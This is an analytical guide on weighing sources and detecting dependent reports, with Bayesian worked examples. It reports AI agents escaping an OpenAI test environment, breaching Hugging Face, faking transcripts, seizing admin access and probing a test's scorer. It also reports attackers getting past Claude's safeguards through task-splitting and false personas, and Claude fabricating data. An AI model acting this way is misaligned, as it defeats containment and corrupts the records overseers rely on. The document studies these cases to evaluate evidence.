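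The note should be short and sit next to the claim. Two experiments suggest that new information about a source's reliability changes analysts' judgements less when they have a lot of material to read, so readers may well ignore a warning that appears late in a long report.

### An outside evaluator

When the source is an evaluator, readers can use the access entry to interpret a test that found nothing. Charnock and colleagues describe two kinds of access deeper than black-box access. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access includes the model's full inner workings and the ability to retrain it. An evaluator limited to the public product may also face safeguards that hide what the model can do and usage limits that allow too few trials.

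Limited access weakens reassuring results most, because a model's failure to show a dangerous capability is already weaker evidence than a success. Positive results can also be wrong, and Charnock and colleagues expect more time and information to reduce both exaggerated and missed findings.

Evaluators also depend on what the developer tells them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company at the lower levels, and could rule out significant deception by it only at the highest. The paper placed the best practice of early 2026 at the first level and judged the top two not yet feasible. "Independently assessed" therefore didn't mean then that the assessor could have caught a developer hiding something important.

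The same paper reports that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, and that the contracts are rarely public. A source note should state exactly what control the developer had. A company that may only correct factual errors has little power over the conclusion. One that may redact secrets has more power, as METR's heavily redacted October 2026 assessment of Anthropic showed. A company that can block publication also controls which results the public sees.

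Suppose a developer hires ten evaluators, three of them find a serious problem, and it allows only the other seven to publish. Each of the seven reports may be accurate and honest, yet together they would badly mislead a reader who didn't know about the missing three. Where the developer had a veto, a published alarming result may deserve extra weight because the developer had a reason to block it, though not always, since a frightening capability can also impress investors and customers.

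Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more auditing. That work also makes their account of the contracts partly first-hand, so the note should record both the potential gain and the first-hand knowledge.

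### A company reporting misuse of its own model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) summarises the 13-page report's main claims: the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate 80 to 90% of the intrusion work against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic had "high confidence" in the attribution. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into small tasks and adopting false personas.

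Anthropic also disclosed that Claude sometimes overstated its findings and made up data, including login details that didn't work. This disclosure makes the report more credible, because a company interested only in advertising its model would probably have left it out.

Many security researchers were unimpressed. Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* quotes one of them, Kevin Beaumont, on the "complete lack of IoCs". IoCs, or indicators of compromise, are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that let other defenders search their own records for the same attacker. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covers doubts about the automation figure. An analysis in SC Media notes that Anthropic hadn't explained how it identified the group. It adds that only a "handful"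 of the 30 targets were compromised, a share it estimates at roughly 10 to 17%.

There is a reasonable case for withholding the indicators. Publishing them can show attackers which of their servers and tools defenders have identified, and some details could expose the victims. The prompts that fooled Claude would help imitators. Beaumont himself thought that existing defences would probably detect the open-source tools involved, in which case the indicators would have added little protection. But the attackers would have known they had been detected when they lost their accounts, so keeping old network addresses secret became less useful over time. Anthropic could also have let an outside security firm examine the indicators and publish its conclusion.

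The indicators would have settled less than the argument implied, because Anthropic was making three claims that need different checks. Indicators could help the targets confirm that the intrusions happened, but they couldn't confirm the 80 to 90% figure. To check that, an outsider would need to read the conversations stored by Anthropic and know whether the company counted commands, hours or something else. The attribution to China needs evidence about the people behind the accounts, which a government or another security firm tracking the same group might have.

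The attribution has little public confirmation. When SC Media published its analysis, no government intelligence agency had publicly supported it, and no agency or victim appears to have published its own evidence since. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, lists the campaign and calls the group "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. The listing shows that MITRE took the report seriously, but not that it saw separate evidence. The entry for GTG-1002 in Malpedia, a library of malware research, leads back to Anthropic's report.

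A source note for the case could read as follows:

| Question | Entry for GTG-1002 |
|---|---|
| Access | Direct for what the attackers typed and Claude did; indirect for effects on the targets' machines |
| Method | Investigation of activity on its own service; no published method for the attribution |
| Motive | Publicity for Claude's abilities and Anthropic's security work, at the cost of admitting that safeguards failed |
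| Record | Earlier misuse reports, including one that Beaumont also called odd |
| Payment | Anthropic's own staff did the work |
| Veto | Anthropic controlled publication |
| Withholding | Indicators, evidence for the attribution and the full conversations |

It is reasonable to believe that attackers misused Claude in a serious campaign, because Anthropic could see the activity directly and was admitting a failure. The automation figure deserves less confidence until Anthropic explains how it was calculated, and the attribution remains Anthropic's judgement.

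### An anonymous insider

An anonymous insider leaves most of the source note blank, so the reader can't check the person's job, motive or record, and the Admiralty letter has to be F. A trusted intermediary, such as a journalist, a lawyer or an official inspector, can fill in many of the blanks without naming the insider.

The intermediary first confirms that the insider is a real person with the job he claims. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, already lets people report violations anonymously through a lawyer, who must certify that he has checked their government-issued identification. For an AI company, the intermediary could also examine the insider's contract or payslip, but shouldn't call the company to ask whether he works there.

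Access is harder to check than identity, because a real employee may not have seen a particular test. The intermediary can ask which version of the model the testers used, who was present and what the results looked like, then compare the answers with documents or other people's accounts. He should also ask whether the insider ran the test, watched it, read the results or heard about them from a colleague, because even an honest insider is often a relay for part of the story.

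A company can give each employee a slightly different copy of a memo, so publishing the exact wording could identify the person who leaked it. The intermediary can read the original, publish only a paraphrase, and have a second trusted person confirm that the paraphrase is fair. This protects the insider, but readers can't check the original wording.

The published description of a source also has to inform readers without exposing the source. "A person who took part in the test" is useful, but it could identify the source if only five people took part. Readers learn almost nothing from the safer "a person familiar with the matter." If sixty employees received the results, "a person who read the results" gives away little about the source's identity and still establishes the most important fact about their access, that they saw the results themselves. Axios could have used descriptions like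 this to show how many of its two dozen sources on concealed reasoning had seen a test themselves, and whether they were describing the same test.

Readers who need more can send the seven questions to the intermediary, who clears his answers with the insider before replying. Because the intermediary is named, readers can judge his record, but his checks establish only who the insider is and what the insider could have seen. German intelligence knew who the Iraqi defector called Curveball was, but he had invented his account of mobile weapons laboratories.

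An intermediary also has to explain the limits of confidentiality before the insider says anything sensitive. The ODNI ombudsman confidentially hears analysts' complaints about biased or politicised reports, but that confidentiality does not cover significant misconduct or violations of law or ethics. An AI company employee who wants to report a concealed test result might be describing such misconduct, or might have broken a confidentiality agreement by speaking. A lawyer is therefore often a safer first contact than an official, because the lawyer's duty is to the insider.

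## Finding out whether several reports are independent

After grading several sources, a reader still has to decide how many to count as independent. Reports are independent when their errors are unrelated, and coming from different organisations doesn't guarantee this. For example, two strangers who analyse the same faulty spreadsheet are not independent. Two colleagues may come close to independence if they run separate tests on separate equipment.

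Independence also has to be judged separately for each finding. Two reports on a break-in may have separate evidence that it happened but rely on the same evidence about who did it.

### What reports can share

Five kinds of sharing account for most of the trouble, and a direct question to the writer can expose each of them.

| What the reports share | How one error gets into both | Question to ask |
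|---|---|---|
| An informant | Two reporters speak to the same engineer, who misremembers a result | Who told you, and did they also talk to the other writer? |
| Data | Two analysts receive the same incomplete logs | Who collected the records, and who chose which ones you got? |
| A test set or method | Two laboratories use a test with errors in its answer key | Whose tasks, scoring rules and software did you use? |
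| A funder or gatekeeper | A developer allows only reassuring results to appear | Who paid, who gave access, and who could block or edit the report? |
| One of the reports | The second writer reads the first and then interprets an unclear result the same way | What had you read when you reached your conclusion? |

People who check carefully for other links between reports can still overlook a shared method. ExploitGym is a set of exercises that test whether an AI model can break into software through a specified flaw. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Two laboratories that share no staff, money or data could therefore record the same failures, many of them caused by faults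 in the exercises. They would discover this only if somebody examined the exercises or used a different test.

Two teams can make the same errors even when they share almost nothing. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program, which different people had written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Later theorists explained that some inputs are hard, so different programmers tend to get the same ones wrong. Evaluators could similarly all miss a capability that takes an unusual prompt to bring out. The five questions can expose dependence, but good answers to all five don't prove that the reports are independent.

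Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors of AI agents (models that take actions through software) to grade their independence from 0 to 3 on three points: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor's own AI tools share with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. This is strict but sensible, since even an auditor with no financial ties to a company can't find a fault that someone has deleted from the logs.

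### Shared mistakes

Writers often can't or won't answer questions, so a reader may have to look for signs of copying in the reports themselves. The best signs are shared mistakes. Two students who give the same right answer in an exam probably both knew it, but if they give the same strange wrong answer, one may well have copied from the other.

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turned this idea into a method for databases. In its example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Source A is right about all five. Sources D and E copied from C, and E introduced a new error. The wrong entries are in italics.

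| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | *Berkeley* | MIT | MIT | *Microsoft* |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | *Wisconsin* | *Wisconsin* | *Wisconsin* |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | *AT&T* | *BEA* | *BEA* | *BEA* |
| Halevy | Google | Google | *Univ. of Washington* | *Univ. of Washington* | *Univ. of Washington* |

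Someone who took a majority vote would get Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because C's mistakes each count three times.

A shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared right answer. Suppose, hypothetically, that an independent source gets one entry in five wrong, that each entry has ten equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier copies four entries in five and fills in the rest independently. Two independent sources will agree on the right answer 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and on a wrong answer only 0.4% of the time, because both must be wrong (0.2 × 0.2) and make the same one of ten possible mistakes. If one source copies from the other, these figures rise to about 77% and 16%. Copying therefore makes a shared right answer only 1.2 times as likely, but a shared wrong answer about 40 times as likely.

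Sources C and D share two right answers and three wrong ones. Multiplying the ratios for all five entries shows that this pattern is about 94,000 times more likely if one of them copied than if neither did. A and B agree on three entries, all correct, and disagree on the other two. Their pattern is about 14 times more likely if neither copied.

You have to know which answers are wrong before you can use them to find the copiers. Dong and colleagues therefore start with a provisional vote, estimate who copied, give the copiers' votes less weight, and repeat until the answers stop changing. In the example, ignoring D and E corrects the answers for Dewitt and Halevy but leaves a three-way tie over Carey's employer. By then source A has proved more accurate than the others, so giving its vote extra weight breaks the tie correctly.

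The calculation doesn't show who copied from whom. If a source is much more or much less accurate on the shared entries than on the rest, it probably took the shared ones from somewhere else. The method also assumes that independent sources rarely make the same mistake, which isn't true of popular mistakes. Many people still believe that GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker without human help, so two articles that repeat this may have got it from different places.

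A capability claim has fewer entries to compare than a database, so a reader has to use incidental details such as dates, job titles and version numbers. Paganini, for example, placed Senator Warner's June 2026 remark about Mythos in the wrong Senate committee. A later article with the same error probably got it from Paganini, directly or through someone else. Naming the right committee would not identify an article's source.

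### Planted markers

An investigator can plant a mistake and see where it turns up, instead of waiting for a rare one to occur. Google did this to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, after its engineers noticed in 2010 that a misspelled search for an eyelid operation, tarsorrhaphy, had begun to bring up Google's top result on Bing. Google had found the page by correcting the spelling, but Bing showed no sign of having done so.

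The engineers then chose about 100 search terms that almost nobody would type, such as "hiybbprqag", and made Google return an unrelated page for each. Twenty engineers took home laptops with Internet Explorer and the Bing toolbar, both set up to send browsing data to Microsoft. From 17 December they searched for the terms on Google and clicked on the planted pages. Within a couple of weeks, Bing was returning the planted page for seven to nine of the terms.

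Google published the results in February 2011 and accused Microsoft of copying. Microsoft denied it, and Harry Shum, who ran Bing's development, said that Bing ranked pages using more than 1,000 signals, including clicks from customers who had agreed to share them. Both companies' accounts fit the evidence. The planted pages show that information from Google's results reached Bing, and the laptops suggest that it travelled through users' clicks. But clicks were probably the only signal Bing had for a nonsense word, so the test doesn't show how much they influenced ordinary searches. The 90 or so terms that produced nothing don't show that Bing was independent, because a copier can easily miss a marker.

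The antivirus company Kaspersky ran a similar test on its competitors and presented it in early 2010. It made 20 harmless files, programmed its own product to label ten of them malicious, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many companies' products and shares the results with those companies. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files. A customer who saw 15 products agree would have found the evidence overwhelming, though the agreement began with one company's deliberate error.

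Kaspersky conceded that some products might have flagged the files because of their own aggressive detection rules. It was also testing its rivals, so it had an interest in the outcome. In 2015, Reuters reported that former employees had accused the company of spending years tricking rivals into flagging harmless files, which Kaspersky denied. Whether or not the accusation is true, false markers can do damage when people act on them, and nobody should plant a false result in a report on a dangerous capability.

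A marker made from accurate information works nearly as well. An evaluator who sends a draft to three agencies could give the length of one test run as 41.2 minutes in the first copy, 41 in the second and "about 40" in the third. If a newspaper later prints 41.2 as its own discovery, the figure probably came from the first agency's copy.

### Timing and wording

An earlier report can't have copied from a later one. Writers may record a finding long before they publish it, so dated notes and logs are better evidence of who had it first than the dates on articles. Timing can also show that a writer had no time to check anything. If a second outlet publishes a detailed story four minutes after the first, it either had the story ready or took it from the first.

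Old stories can also resurface years later. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) mentions the "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines as an example of a false story that spread online. The airline had filed for bankruptcy in 2002. In September 2008, a newspaper article from that year about the filing reappeared online without a clear date. Google News picked it up as new, and a summary reached investors through Bloomberg's terminals. United's shares lost about three-quarters of their value before trading stopped. Anyone who compared the text with the 2002 article would have seen that it was the same story.

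Unusual phrases that appear in two reports are good evidence of copying, and so are the same facts in the same odd order. But both writers may have taken the wording from the same press release, which is a shared source but not necessarily a secret one. Different wording is weak evidence of independence, because anyone can have a chatbot rewrite a report in seconds. Rewriting usually changes the phrases more than the facts, so it helps to compare which facts each report includes and leaves out.

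### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Breached.company later counted "four independent accounts" of the attack, which it said corroborated one another. They came from OpenAI; Hugging Face; METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that reported jointly; and JFrog, whose package-storage software, Artifactory, the agents had exploited. Most of the findings have fewer than four independent sources.

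Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by autonomous agents that the company's own monitoring had detected. The company had analysed a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was involved. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July that the company still hadn't publicly attributed the attack. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 says OpenAI first found evidence of a connection on 20 July. Hugging Face therefore can't have got its basic finding from OpenAI, but OpenAI could have drawn on Hugging Face's disclosure, which it knew about by 17 July, when it contacted the company as a worried customer.

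Details that Hugging Face had not published connected the two investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. These details served the same purpose as planted markers, although nobody had planted them. Only OpenAI has described the exchange, but Hugging Face has since accepted that an OpenAI test was behind the attack.

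Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's later timeline, which combines Hugging Face's own evidence with OpenAI's. The company recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had taken over, then matched the logs to records from its own platform. But its account of the agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment cites OpenAI's blog post. OpenAI (2026) also says it contributed to the timeline.

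On 16 July Hugging Face wrote that two flaws had let the intruder run code. According to the timeline, one of the two only let the agents read files, and OpenAI's August report matches this correction. Hugging Face may have found its mistake alone or learned of it from OpenAI, so the match shouldn't count as a second observation.

The METR and Redwood accounts are one report, by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood, which Redwood also carries on its website. Readers could easily have thought there were two, because Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that two testing organisations had "released their own analysis". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also referred to "reports" in the plural.

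OpenAI supplied both of the team's main datasets. The first was a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board that the agents had built inside Artifactory. The second was about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. The team also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, but couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself or question the internal research model that drove most of the attack.

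At first the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team noted gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 more from a broader search, some of them duplicates. The team then looked for the agents that had written 100 random messages, and estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This was a good check for missing agents, but both sets of records it compared came from OpenAI.

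An error in those records could therefore mislead both OpenAI and the outside team. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. By 19 July agents also had administrator access to the system running the message board, and OpenAI copied the board a day later. The team thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages, but can't rule it out.

The team created another link by having GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. The team warned that this model tended to accept the attacking agents' point of view. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which comes from a different developer, after the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests. A bias specific to GPT-5.6 Sol would be less likely to affect Hugging Face's analysis.

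OpenAI also chose the dates the team could investigate and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues admit that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders affected some judgement calls in drafting, although they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI says that their work informed its own August report, which Wijk and colleagues neither saw in advance nor checked. Agreement between the two August reports therefore adds much less evidence than a second investigation with its own data would.

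| Finding | Source of the evidence | Origins |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face through its system for processing datasets | Hugging Face's platform records; OpenAI's records of its agents | Two |
| The agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July | Hugging Face's account; transcripts from OpenAI | Two |
| The agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment through Artifactory | OpenAI's records | One |
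| About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack | Data from OpenAI, which Wijk and colleagues counted | One |
| The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model | OpenAI's records | One |
| The agents accessed only five customer datasets | Hugging Face's investigation | One |

JFrog could be a second source of evidence for part of the third finding. OpenAI says JFrog helped reproduce the flaws in Artifactory, which would be separate evidence that the flaws exist, but not that the agents escaped through them.

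Early reports agreed on the agents' motive, but a later study reached a different conclusion. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents had broken in to get the solutions to ExploitGym. Hugging Face made the same inference in its timeline about a week later, and Fortune (2026) wrote that Hugging Face's new report provided "receipts". Wijk and colleagues later studied the agents' reasoning and concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring program worked. This explanation is probably better because it draws on more direct evidence, but all of that evidence came from OpenAI.

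### How many chips DeepSeek had

In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, many people repeated that it had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The claim mattered because the US restricted the sale of such chips to China. The public record doesn't settle whether the sources for the claim were only repeating one another, though people often treat it as if they were.

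The earliest public version that is easy to find is a November 2024 post by Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis. He wrote that DeepSeek had over 50,000 "Hopper" chips. The Hopper family includes the powerful H100, which the US had banned from sale to China, and the H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with successive versions of the rules. On 23 January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to the claim on X. Neither Wang nor Musk named a source.

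Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, guessed that Wang was referring to Patel's post. The guess is plausible because the numbers match and someone repeating the post from memory could easily turn "Hopper" into "H100". But 50,000 is a round number that two people could arrive at independently, and Wang ran a company that worked with leading AI developers, so he may have had his own source. In that case, he and Patel disagreed about the type of chip.

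SemiAnalysis published a fuller estimate at the end of January. It still put the total at around 50,000 Hopper chips, but said they were not all H100s. It thought DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, with H20s making up much of the rest. This estimate came from the same firm as Patel's post, so it isn't a second independent estimate. A US House committee's April 2025 report on DeepSeek relied on SemiAnalysis for its chip figures, so the committee is also a relay on this point.

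Other evidence concerns different questions. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, without giving a number. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, the basis for R1. It later disclosed that serving its models to users over one day had taken at most 278 servers, or 2,224 chips. A company can own far more chips than it uses for one task, so the training figure does not refute the 50,000 figure, though some people quoted it as a refutation.

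The claim therefore has two known sources, a detailed public estimate from SemiAnalysis and a statement by Wang whose origin is unknown. Asking Wang who told him would do more to show whether the two are independent than finding more articles with the same number.

### How newsrooms confirm the same story

When one news outlet publishes a scoop, reporters elsewhere try to match it by calling people who might know. Often only a handful of people know, and the person who talked to the first outlet is one of the most likely to talk again. A second and a third outlet can then honestly write that they "confirmed" the story through their own reporting, even though all three may depend on one person's memory.

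Reports that are not independent can look convincing, as a mistake in December 2017 shows. CNN reported that Donald Trump Jr. had received an email on 4 September 2016 offering access to hacked documents from WikiLeaks, apparently before the documents were public. CBS News and NBC News soon reported the same story from their own sources. The Washington Post then obtained the email, which was dated 14 September, the day after WikiLeaks had posted the documents. The outlets have never identified their sources, who may have been the same person or several people who had seen the same wrong date. Either way, the reports were almost certainly not independent, because all three made the same one-digit error.

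Reporters can often find out whether their reports share a source without revealing anyone's name. They can ask an informant, "Did you also talk to the other outlet?" and "Did you see the document yourself?" If the informant agrees, they can then tell readers that their information came from someone who had not spoken to the other outlet. Few stories include such a sentence. Readers of the Associated Press and of Shashank Joshi still can't tell whether one official or two described the Mythos test. Press accounts of Amazon's warning before the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models raise the same problem. When only a few dozen people have seen a model tested, it is safer to assume that several anonymous confirmations came from one informant until an outlet gives some reason to count more.

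## How much a further report should count

A reader who suspects that several confirmations came from one informant still has to decide how much each one should change her mind. She can work this out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. For example, a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9.

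Each report has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model can break into a hospital's network without human help. A tester then reports that it can. The reader thinks the tester would report this 80% of the time if the model had the capability (the hit rate) and 20% of the time if it didn't (the false-alarm rate). The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is 4, so the report multiplies the reader's odds by 4. They rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%.

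Out of 100 claims like this one, 10 would be true and 90 false. A source who is right four times in five would report 8 of the true claims and 18 of the false ones, so only 8 of the 26 reports would be correct. Many people expect a higher proportion from such a source.

Reports from five independent testers with the same record would multiply the odds by 4 five times, or by 1,024 in all, and raise the probability to about 99%. If four of the testers had only copied the first, the probability would stay at 31%, because a copier repeats a false report as readily as a true one. Each copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

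### Choosing the numbers

Nobody knows these percentages precisely, but a reader can try a low and a high value and see whether the decision changes. The false-alarm rate usually deserves the most attention. Never missing the capability would raise the tester's ratio only from 4 to 5, while halving his false alarms would raise it to 8.

The starting probability needs care too. A reader who settled on 10% after seeing headlines about the test has already counted the report once.

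A negative result also has a likelihood ratio, though usually a weak one. If a test detects a real capability half the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a positive result multiplies the odds that the capability exists by 10, while a negative result only cuts them roughly in half (0.5 ÷ 0.95). Better elicitation raises the detection rate, which makes a negative result more informative.

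### When nobody knows who copied

The signs of copying, such as shared mistakes, often leave the reader with only a suspicion. She can put a probability on it. Call c the chance that a later report is a copy of the first. A copy appears for certain, and an independent report appears 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, so the later report's ratio is:

(c + 0.8(1 − c)) ÷ (c + 0.2(1 − c))

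The ratio is 1.5 when c is 0.5 and about 1.07 when c is 0.9. The table applies this to the hospital example, in which the first report has already raised the probability from 10% to 31%.

| The four later reports | Their combined ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 256 | 99% |
| Each has a 50% chance of being a copy | 5.1 | 69% |
| Each has a 90% chance of being a copy | 1.3 | 36% |
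| A 50% chance that all four are copies, otherwise none | 1.4 | 38% |
| All copies | 1 | 31% |

The second and fourth rows look alike but give very different answers. In the second, each writer decides separately whether to copy, so four agreeing reports probably include some real observations. In the fourth, the writers either all worked from one news agency's story or all did their own reporting. Press coverage is often closer to the fourth, so 69% would be too high.

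The formula also applies to the two anonymous accounts of the June 2026 Mythos test, which may have come from the same official. If each account alone had a ratio of 4 and there was an even chance that one person gave both, the second would have a ratio of only 1.5. Together, the two accounts would raise a 10% probability to 40%, or to 64% if the reader knew that they came from different people with unrelated errors.

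### The ceiling on a doubtful origin

These calculations assume that the tester's report depends on what happened in the test. A tester with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a ratio of 16, which raises the probability of the hospital claim from 10% to 64%. If there is a 20% chance that he would report the capability regardless, because he is lying or because his scoring program marks every attempt as a success, the ratio falls to 3.5 and the probability rises only to 28%.

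If the claim is true, the probability that he reports it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.84. If it is false, the probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.24. The ratio of these probabilities is 3.5 rather than 16, which lowers the probability that the claim is true from 64% to 28%. If fifty newspapers repeat his report, the ratio stays at 3.5, because they would have been just as likely to repeat an invented one.

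Making the test more accurate barely helps. Even with a perfect test, the ratio could not exceed 5, because the tester would still report the capability one time in five when the claim was false. In general, the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the chance that the origin would make the report regardless of whether the claim is true.

More successes from the same tester may weaken the evidence. If he reports success in five out of five separate tests, the ratio for the whole set is about 2.3. An honest tester who misses the capability one time in five would succeed five times in a row only about a third of the time, while a liar can claim five successes whenever he likes.

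A report from a second origin helps much more. If another tester with the same weaknesses but no connection to the first made the same report, the combined ratio would be 12.25 and the probability would reach 58%. Having a trusted observer watch the first tester's test could also help. If this cut the chance of an unconditional report from 20% to 5%, the ratio would rise to 8.3 and the probability to 48%.

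The same arithmetic limits how much honest testers can show when they share a tool. In the earlier example, agreement among five testers made the hospital claim 99% likely. If there is a 5% chance that they all used a scoring program that passes every attempt, the probability drops to 44%. A reader with five agreeing reports should therefore probably look for a shared fault before looking for a sixth report.

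### Combining estimates

Some reports give a number, such as how many chips a company owns. A reader can average several estimates, but the average improves slowly if their errors are related. The effective sample size is the number of independent estimates that would give an equally accurate average:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of estimates and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The formula assumes that the estimates are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation.

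Suppose ten analysts estimate how many chips a company has, each with a typical error of 10,000. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates has a typical error of about 3,200. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5, the ten estimates count as only about 1.8 independent ones, and the average has a typical error of about 7,400. Even a thousand such analysts would count as only about two, because the effective number of independent estimates cannot exceed 1 ÷ r.

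The best way to find r is to compare the analysts' past errors, which requires old estimates whose true answers later came out. Without those, a cautious reader can use covariance intersection, a method that Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997 for combining estimates whose correlation is unknown. For two estimates a and b it uses these formulas:

P⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

combined estimate = P(ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b)

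A and B describe the uncertainty of the two estimates, P describes the uncertainty of the combined one, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1 that the reader chooses to make P as small as possible. When each estimate is a single number, A and B are variances (squared typical errors), and the best ω is always 0 or 1. The reader therefore keeps the more precise estimate and ignores the other, which might add no new information.

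The method is more useful when each report covers several quantities. Suppose two teams estimate how long a model and a skilled person each need for a task, and an official wants to know the difference. The first team's estimates are typically off by 1 hour for the model and 3 hours for the person, and the second team's by the reverse. If each team's two errors are unrelated, the difference calculated from either team's estimates alone is typically off by about 3.2 hours.

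Combining the two teams' estimates as if they were independent would reduce the typical error to 1.3 hours. Covariance intersection, with equal weights, gives 1.9 hours. The larger figure is safe however the two teams' errors are related, provided each team has described its own uncertainty honestly. If the official has good evidence that the teams are independent, she can use the smaller figure.

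### When dependent reports add something

An outlet that checks a claim before repeating it adds some evidence for the claim. Suppose a newspaper drops half of the false claims it receives and a tenth of the true ones. It is then 1.8 times as likely to publish a true claim as a false one (0.9 ÷ 0.5), so publication would raise the probability of the hospital claim from 31% to 44%. Reuters relayed the *Financial Times* report on AI companies' security without verifying it, so its report added no such evidence.

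People who repeat a source without checking it can still add a little evidence if each might have misread it. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two friends, Alex and Jessie, who each predict a thunderstorm. In the example, weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, and the paper's figures imply that each friend passes a forecast on correctly 80% of the time. Alex's prediction raises the probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. Jessie's then raises it to 82% if she used a separate forecast, or to 76% if she used the same one.

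Jessie's prediction helps in the second case because it reduces the chance that Alex misread the forecast. But even if a hundred friends relayed that one forecast, the probability could not pass 80%, because the forecast is wrong one time in five. Similarly, several journalists who read the same evaluation can reassure a reader about what the evaluator wrote, but not about whether the evaluator was right.

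The calculation becomes harder if the listener hears only from a third friend, Danny, who has combined what Alex and Jessie told him. Pilditch and colleagues point out that the usual probability models can't show how much to discount Danny's report. The listener would first have to supply figures for how Danny reacts to each combination of reports, and Danny may not know that both friends used the same forecast. An official who receives a summary saying "multiple sources agree" has the same problem, and the best remedy is to ask for the sources.

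A dependent report is occasionally worth more than an independent one. *Dependencies in evidential reports* (Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can happen when a reader has only one of two reports or when the two disagree. In an example from *Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018), two experts, Bailey and Campbell, investigate whether sabotage caused a plane crash, starting from a 50% chance that it did. Each is wrong 20% of the time when working alone. If Bailey reads Campbell's report first, her error rate falls to 10% when Campbell is right and rises to 40% when Campbell is wrong.

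| Reports the reader has seen | Bailey worked alone | Bailey had read Campbell's report |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey reports sabotage | 80% | 84% |
| Bailey reports sabotage, Campbell reports none | 50% | 60% |
| Both report sabotage | 94% | 90% |

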